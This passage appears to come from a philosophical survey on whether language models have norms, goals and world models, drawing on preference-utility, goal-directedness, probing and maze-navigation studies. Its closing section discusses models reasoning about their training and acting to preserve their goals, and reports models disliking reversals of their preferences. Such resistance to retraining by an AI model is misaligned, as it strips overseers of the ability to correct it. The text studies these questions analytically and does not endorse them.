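A follow-up by Flint and colleagues (2026) found that the verdict can depend on group size. They had agents choose between two words, and simulated large populations using the models' measured preferences. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. This threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words. Above it, the convention fails the third test, although an agent that uses the wrong word still loses 50 points. The third test therefore detects whether a group could have settled on something else, but not whether its members lose anything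 by deviating.

### Stakes from the prompt and stakes from training

The naming game shows that language models can sustain a norm when researchers give them a stake, but it shows little about which norms they would form without one. Anagnou and Salge distinguish two kinds of stake. *Context-level* stakes, such as an instruction to collect points, last only while the text is in the model's context. *Emulated* stakes are acquired in training, and the model carries them into every conversation.

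Conformity seems to reflect an emulated stake, because nobody told the models in the first experiment to agree with the group. Further training to follow instructions made some conform much less, so the tendency probably came from the earlier stage, when they learned to predict human text.

Some models seem to conform for social reasons, not only because they treat a majority as evidence. Bito and colleagues (2026) had six models vote in a simulated meeting on a question with no correct answer. Conformity rose when the other participants supposedly had extra information. In five of the models, it also rose when the vote was public instead of secret, or would count in a performance review. These five behaved as if other people's opinions of them mattered, so others could in principle influence them through approval and disapproval.

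Training resembles being held to account, since people reward some answers and not others. Anagnou and Salge accept that training is a form of social maintenance, but one in which the developer supplies the stake by designing the reward. Once training ends, the reward is gone, and a model that refuses to give out poison recipes is repeating a pattern that people maintained during training. Its users maintain the pattern only if their reactions still affect what the model does.

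Anagnou and Salge agree with the enactivists that language models have no stake in their own continued existence, so they regard all of these stakes as "as-if". Sanctions might still work on the models. To find out, Anagnou and Salge propose putting models in groups whose members can actually reward and punish one another, without telling them what to value, and comparing versions of the same model before and after fine-tuning. They would measure the models' behaviour rather than their statements, because a model may apologise when reprimanded and then carry on as before.

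## What behaviour and measurement reveal about inner structure

A language model's behaviour is better evidence of its norms than its own descriptions of them. But structural theorists ground agency in the organisation that produces behaviour, so they need a way to infer that organisation from behaviour. If only one kind of organisation could produce agent-like behaviour, structural and attributional theorists would count the same systems as agents and disagree only about why they are agents.

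### The agent structure problem

Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, a question researchers call the *agent structure problem*. John Wentworth and Alex Altair have tried to make it precise enough to answer. Agent-like behaviour here means steering the surroundings towards a narrow range of outcomes in many different environments. The working hypothesis is that agent-like structure has three parts: a world model, a planning process that uses the model to predict each action's outcome, and a representation of values that ranks the predicted outcomes.

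The variety of environments matters because a simple mechanism can succeed in a simple environment. A robot that keeps its left hand on the wall will get out of any loop-free maze without a map or plan. A thermostat can keep a room warm in cold weather, but not if somebody opens the windows and cuts the power. A device that kept the room at 20 °C despite all such interference would seem to need a good deal of information about houses and people.

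Block's lookup table is a counterexample to inferring structure from behaviour, since a table could copy the behaviour of any agent. One way to exclude it is to limit the system's size. If a system receives one bit of information at each step, a table needs about a million rows to cover every sequence of 20 steps and about 10³⁰ to cover every sequence of 100. A much shorter program that performs equally well must compress the table, and the hope is that good compression requires agent-like structure. However, a limit that is too tight will exclude agents as well.

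Garrabrant's version of the claim includes causal history, so the agent-like architecture may be in the program, in whatever produced the program, or in the process that brought it to our attention. Chess programmers searched through positions to compute their endgame tables, so the search is in the tables' history. Garrabrant also considers a wasp that responds to the same stimulus with the same fixed routine. Perhaps evolution did the searching, and the wasp only carries out the result. This rescues the claim, but the structure may then belong to the programmers or to natural selection instead of to the system that behaves like an agent.

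Even a compact system might not have separate parts for modelling and planning. A program could sample a possible world at random, adjust its plan slightly to do better in that world, discard the world and repeat. It could arrive at a good plan without storing its overall picture of what the world is like. Anyone trying to prove that agents must have a certain structure therefore has to say what counts as having it, and there is no agreed measure of that.

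Kagan and colleagues avoid inferring agency from success, since the best poker player may lose because of bad cards. They instead propose a necessary condition, that the rule by which a system transforms its inputs must change as a result of the system's own activity. Memory alone does not meet this condition. An ordinary thermostat fails because it always applies the same rule. A language model with fixed weights is harder to classify. Earlier words alter how it handles later ones, but by a fixed rule, so the verdict depends on whether a change in its internal state counts as a change of rule. Kagan and colleagues intend the condition only as a minimum, so a system could meet it without having norms.

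### How to read a world model off a policy

Mathematicians have made more progress with the world model, one of the three parts. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that anyone who knows how a sufficiently capable agent would act can work out how its environment behaves.

They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent always sees which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. The probabilities governing the environment stay the same over time. The agent receives a goal as input and chooses its actions without using chance. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a door and then pressing a button, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

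The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It only has to satisfy a *regret bound*, which limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent:

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible agent achieves it)

If δ is 0.1, the agent is at least 90% as likely to succeed as the best possible agent. The bound must hold for every goal up to the maximum depth, although the proof uses only a small family of them.

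Let *p* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues give a procedure that calculates an estimate *p̂* from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If *p* is 0.75, for example, the largest possible errors are as follows:

| Maximum depth of goals | Error if δ = 0.1 | Error if δ = 0.9 |
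|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The error in the world model shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals. An agent that can handle long enough goals must encode an accurate world model in its policy, even if it is only a tenth as likely to succeed as the best possible agent.

The procedure makes the agent choose between two ways of achieving a goal. In the earlier example, the mouse on the icy floor moves right with probability 0.75 when it chooses right. A researcher who doesn't know this probability gives the mouse the goal of choosing right from the middle square 20 times and ending up on the right either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. The mouse's first move commits it to one of these two alternatives.

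The mouse can't influence the ice, so it does best by committing to whichever result is more likely. The mouse will slide to the right more than 14 times with probability 0.62, but more than 15 times with probability 0.41. The best possible mouse therefore bets on "more than *k*" when *k* is 14 and on "at most *k*" when *k* is 15. The researcher sees it switch at 15 and estimates the probability of sliding right as 15/20, or 0.75. A mouse with a δ of 0.4 may get the questions about 14 and 15 wrong, because the two possible results for each are close enough in probability. It could switch anywhere from 14 to 16, giving an estimate between 0.70 and 0.80.

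The argument fails for agents whose goals concern only what happens next. Richens and colleagues prove that the behaviour of even a perfect such agent need not reveal anything about the probabilities. If the agent moves right to reach a square immediately, we may learn that right is the best move, but not whether it works 60% or 90% of the time.

They also tested the procedure on agents they trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals and so violated the regret bound. The procedure still recovered the environment with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as we would expect from the theorem.

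Richens and colleagues claim that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. This distinction matters for the agent structure problem because the procedure uses only what the agent would do, so a lookup table that satisfied the regret bound would contain a world model in the same sense. The theorem therefore can't show whether a system plans or looks up its answers.

A capable system's behaviour does limit how we can interpret it. We could interpret Virgo and colleagues' counting machine as believing in either of two quite different coins. But once we know an agent's goals and how well it achieves them, its policy determines the real probabilities in its environment within a margin of error, though the agent's beliefs may differ from these. Richens and colleagues can recover those beliefs if they assume that the agent acts nearly optimally given what it believes,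 but this presupposes that it has beliefs.

### Chance, hidden states and memory

Real agents rarely see everything, and many act partly at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to both cases, provided that δ is below 1/2. The limit is needed because an agent could answer every either-or question by tossing a coin. It would be right half the time, so it would always do at least half as well as the best possible agent, but we could learn nothing from its answers.

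With *n* attempts at the action in question, which takes goals of depth 2*n* + 1, the error is at most

√[2p(1 − p)L / n] + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)]

For the icy floor, with a δ of 0.1 and 100 attempts, this comes to about 0.07. Cifuentes also shows that a simpler family of goals, each offering a choice of two sequences, is enough for deterministic agents.

Cifuentes points out an odd consequence of the extension to hidden states. Even if every state looks the same to an optimal agent, its first choice reveals how the environment works, though the agent may never learn whether it has achieved anything. This happens because the goals refer to the true states, which the agent can't see. After its first choice, the agent can move at random until it has made enough attempts. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent might not need to know the hidden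 environment.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, uses predictions about observations instead, and requires the agent to perform well only on average. Suppose a delivery robot passes a sign and then reaches a junction that looks the same whatever the sign said. If the sign pointed left, turning left leads to the depot with probability 0.9, and otherwise it does so with probability 0.1. An examiner asks the robot to bet on whether turning left will lead to the depot. Its regret, the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible chance of winning, is

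w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

where *w* is the probability that it makes the worse bet and *m* is the distance between the true probability and 1/2. Here *m* is 0.4, so a robot that is certain to make the worse bet has a regret of 0.89. A robot that has forgotten the sign must bet in the same way in both situations. The more often it is right in one, the more often it is wrong in the other, so its average regret over the two is 0.44 whatever it does. If a robot does better than this, its memory must distinguish the two signs.

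A single bet shows only whether the robot's probability is above or below 1/2. To find the probability, the examiner can offer a choice between betting on the depot and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and vary that chance. Nayebi proves that low average regret on such choices is enough to recover the probabilities approximately.

This theorem constrains the system's memory, not just its policy, so it comes closer to what a structural theorist wants. Nayebi also proves that if two agents do nearly perfectly on the same tests and remember only what they need, they must draw the same distinctions in memory, though they may label them differently. But an agent has to draw only the distinctions its tests require, so a robot that never has to bet on the depot can forget the sign. A table with a row for every history draws all these distinctions and more, so the theorem doesn't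 exclude such a table either.

If the best bet depends on which of several hidden regimes the agent is in, its memory must keep track of the regime. Nayebi compares the resulting internal variables to emotions, because they last and can affect how the agent handles many tasks, but makes no claim about feelings. The variables only track what the examiner will reward, and the theorem does not imply that the reward matters to the agent, though a structural theorist might see the beginnings of values in such variables.

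None of these theorems yields norms, because the goals are inputs. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two more familiar calculations. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their own procedure derives a world model from a policy and its goals, so someone has to supply the goals first. A mouse that meets the regret bound for every goal will run to the cheese or avoid it, depending on which the researcher requests.

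A norm of the system's own might instead show up as a goal it won't pursue. A model that would never help to poison people would do badly if given that goal, so a theorem about agents that pursue every goal would not apply to it. But it could still satisfy the bound for the few harmless goals that the proof uses. A capable model can therefore have an accurate world model with or without norms.

Structural theorists and Dennett both expect capable agents to carry information about their surroundings, so finding a world model in a system does not favour either thesis. Evidence that separates the theses would have to concern what a system values.

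### Whether language models have consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such evidence by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. One of the 500 outcomes was receiving a pet parrot, and another was AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

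They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average utilities are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

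Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a lamp and a lamp to a parrot. In the largest models, under 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were random.

This shows that the models rank outcomes, but not that they value them. A program that always picks the longer description would never have circular preferences. Mazeika and colleagues ran other tests that such a program would be less likely to pass. As models became more capable, the utility they gave to a gamble came closer to the average utility of its possible results, even when they had to work out the probabilities themselves. They also valued some situations as means to others, so a model might prefer a situation with a 70% chance of leading to a good outcome over one with a 20% chance. This pattern disappeared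 when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities.

In a further test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the rankings carry over from forced choices to open questions, but the rankings leave many answers unexplained.

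The method of combining answers also affects what counts as a preference. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, averaging over the two orders makes it look indifferent between the options. Averaging may be the best way to handle this bias, but some of the apparent indifference could be a habit of answering "A". The preferences may also belong to a character the model is playing rather than to the model as a whole.

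One of the most widely discussed results concerns how GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued human lives. Mazeika and colleagues inferred that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They did not get this figure by asking for it. They fitted a curve to the model's choices about different numbers of people,

U(N) = a · ln N + b

with separate values of *a* and *b* for each country, and calculated which numbers had equal utility. When somebody asks the model directly, it may deny that it prefers one country's people to another's.

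Mazeika and colleagues take the model's choices to reveal its real values. But if a person said that all lives matter equally and then made choices that favoured some lives over others, we might say that the person was biased by their own standards. A system can likewise have preferences that conflict with its norms. Researchers could test whether equality is a norm for the model by showing it the pattern in its choices and checking whether it then chooses differently, including on later questions that don't mention the pattern.

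An attributional theorist would regard the fitted utilities as a good interpretation to the extent that they predict further choices. A structural theorist who thinks models have values would also expect consistent choices, but would require an internal state that helps produce them. The choices alone therefore can't show which position is right.

To look inside the models, the researchers trained linear probes, simple programs that take a weighted sum of a network's internal activity, to predict the utility of each outcome. In larger models, the probes' predictions were almost as accurate as the fitted utilities. A structural theorist would hope for this result, but a probe can read information that has no effect on the model's answer. Similarly, a thermostat's temperature can be read from the length of its metal casing, which expands in the heat, but only the metal strip inside operates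 the switch. To show that a model's internal ranking governs its choices, researchers would have to alter the ranking and see whether the choices changed to match. The probing experiment did not include this step.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained a model's preferences to resemble those of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's political biases decreased, including in scenarios unlike those it was trained on. We would not expect the change to spread if each preference had been an isolated habit. Still, the result is consistent with both theses. On the view that agency is grounded in structure, the training altered a shared cause of the model's choices, while on the view that agency is attributed, it altered a general pattern in them.

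### Whether models use their abilities for a goal

A system that has a goal should make an effort to achieve it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, distinguish this from being good at the task. They compare a model's performance, *R*, with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (R − R_random) / (R_full − R_random)

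Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. Random choices would produce a tower of 15 cm on average, the model's full abilities would produce one of 18 cm, and the model builds one of 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

To estimate the full-ability figure, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately. For the tower task, they asked the models to estimate the height of a single block from noisy measurements. Each measurement was usually off by up to about a tenth of the block's height, or 0.8 cm for an 8 cm block. Averaging 16 measurements would reduce this to about 0.2 cm. They then simulated which towers a model would have built if it had always measured as carefully as it did when measuring was its only task.

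The experiments covered eight models in the spring of 2025, with three to five blocks and 30 runs per setting. The tasks included building tall towers and dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some tasks, the models also had to carry out their plans while a fifth of their actions went wrong at random. Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full scores.

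Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and went ahead without doing so. It seems to have recognised a standard and then ignored it, which in a person we would call failing by their own standard, perhaps through impatience. For the model, we need to know whether the sentence about measuring influenced its behaviour at all, or whether the model wrote it only because such remarks are common in text about measurement.

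The scores reflect something fairly stable, since the models ranked in roughly the same order on each of the four main tasks, and mostly also on a test of whether they would rebuild a tower after it fell. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, though not to its full ability, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its performance worse. Everitt and colleagues found that the longer texts produced by larger tasks did not explain the drop in performance.

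Even so, the measure assumes that the model's goal is the one in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that models may have other aims from training, such as keeping their answers short. A model that aims for both a tall tower and a short answer may be pursuing its goals perfectly well when it stops after one measurement. An attributional theorist would adopt this reading if it predicted more of what the model does elsewhere, while a structural theorist would ask whether something in the model weighs length against accuracy. Both would expect stable differences between models, so the experiment doesn't decide between their views. It does count against the simpler view that a system has whatever goal its instructions specify, since the same instructions influenced some models more than others.

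### Looking for beliefs and plans inside a model

A model may act badly because it doesn't care about a goal or because it is mistaken about the situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these causes by examining a model's internal activity. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI, to navigate grid mazes with 7 to 15 squares on each side. The model could always see a text version of the whole maze.

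The model did worse in larger and more complicated mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key every time. When the researchers removed the door, so that the key was useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from text about games that keys are usually worth having.

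In this small example, two standards compete. The prompt set the exit as the model's goal, but something the model had learned drew it towards the key. An interpreter could attribute to it a weak desire for keys, which fits the wrong moves. Someone who looks for norms in training would say that fetching keys had become a habit because it usually helps. Neither has reason yet to say that the model failed by its own standard, because the researchers did not test whether it would correct the habit once someone pointed it out.

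Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activity before it began to reason. A probe with an extra layer identified about 70% of squares correctly. It did best on grids of 11 squares a side, where a linear probe reached only 39%. The reconstructed maps usually put the exit and the model's position in about the right place, but often missed walls.

On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal in the reconstructed maze. About 58% of its moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one. The researchers conclude that many of the model's errors come from an imprecise representation of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

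The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because about 87% of the model's moves were optimal in the real maze. The reconstruction therefore explained the moves slightly less well than the real maze did. The researchers think this is because they limited the probe to one position for the exit and one for the model. When they allowed several candidate positions, the reconstructed mazes explained more of the moves than the real ones did. But with more candidates, more moves will count as correct by chance.

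After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the maze maps reconstructed by probing fell from about 75% to 60%, while another probe became better at predicting the model's next move, with accuracy rising from 41.5% to 66.5%. This fits the idea that the model first represents the maze and then uses that representation to choose a move.

To test whether the representation has this role, the researchers replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a maze in which the exit or the model was somewhere else. Replacing the activity they had read from one layer had no effect, although it should have redirected the model if that activity governed the choice. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activity in all the layers at once, either at the text of the maze or just before the answer. Replacing everything the model computes about the text of a maze is much like showing it another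 maze, so the change in its moves tells us little about which internal states matter. The information may be spread across many layers, in which case a more precise intervention could still succeed.

Experiments that alter a model's internal representations bear most directly on the structural thesis. If researchers could find a representation of a value, change it and see the model's choices change across many unrelated situations, they would have good evidence that the value governs the model's conduct as a setting governs a thermostat's. The maze experiment concerned positions, not values, and gave only a weak result. If such experiments kept failing for models that seemed to have firm values, structural theorists would have to say that those values lay elsewhere or did not exist.

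Experiments on a model's internal states can count against a particular structural claim, but they can't easily refute the attributional thesis. Dennett holds that an attribution can be correct even if no part of the system corresponds to it, so repeated failures to find such a part would not count against his view. Finding one would not either, because it would only explain why the system's behaviour shows the pattern it does. Refuting the thesis would require two systems that behave alike in every situation but differ in their norms, and the dispute between the two sides is about whether such systems could exist.

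### Models that consider their own training

If a standard belongs to a system, we might expect the system to keep it when something threatens to take it away. Mazeika and colleagues tested for this by asking models about futures in which their preferences had been reversed. The larger a model was, the more it disliked reversals of the preferences it held most strongly. The researchers point out that expressing dislike in a questionnaire doesn't show that models resist changes to their values.

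A language model's behaviour during training would be stronger evidence than its answers to questions. For example, a model might reason, unprompted, about how its actions in training will shape later models, and then act to protect goals it believes its developers want. The same reasoning could lead a model to preserve bad goals.

If a model acted to preserve its goals during training, that would be interesting partly because training resembles the decay that threatens a living cell. A goal may disappear as the model's weights change unless something keeps it there. By preserving its goals, the model would help maintain part of what makes it act as it does, which a thermostat does not do for its setting. The resemblance is limited, since the developer's equipment does the maintaining, and a model that lost the goal would go on running just as well.

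The imagined model protects these goals because it takes them to be its developers' goals. They could still be its own, as a child can adopt a parent's standard of honesty. But if the model would drop a goal as soon as it learned that the developers had changed their minds, its more basic norm would be to do what the developers want. An experimenter could test for this by telling the model in some runs that the developers no longer want the goal.

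Both theses could account for such a model. An attributional theorist would say that the model aims to protect the goal if this interpretation predicts what it does in other training tasks, such as whether it accepts a lower reward to keep the goal. A structural theorist would also require the written reasoning, or whatever lies behind it, to help produce those actions. Researchers could test this by removing the passage about later models and letting the model continue, or by telling it that nobody will train on its answer. If its actions stayed the same either way, the reasoning would probably be a commentary on behaviour that had some other cause. If they changed, the concern about training would be helping to cause them, though an attributional theorist could still treat the change as part of the pattern to be interpreted. If the reasoning appeared only occasionally, such tests would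 need many runs to show a difference.
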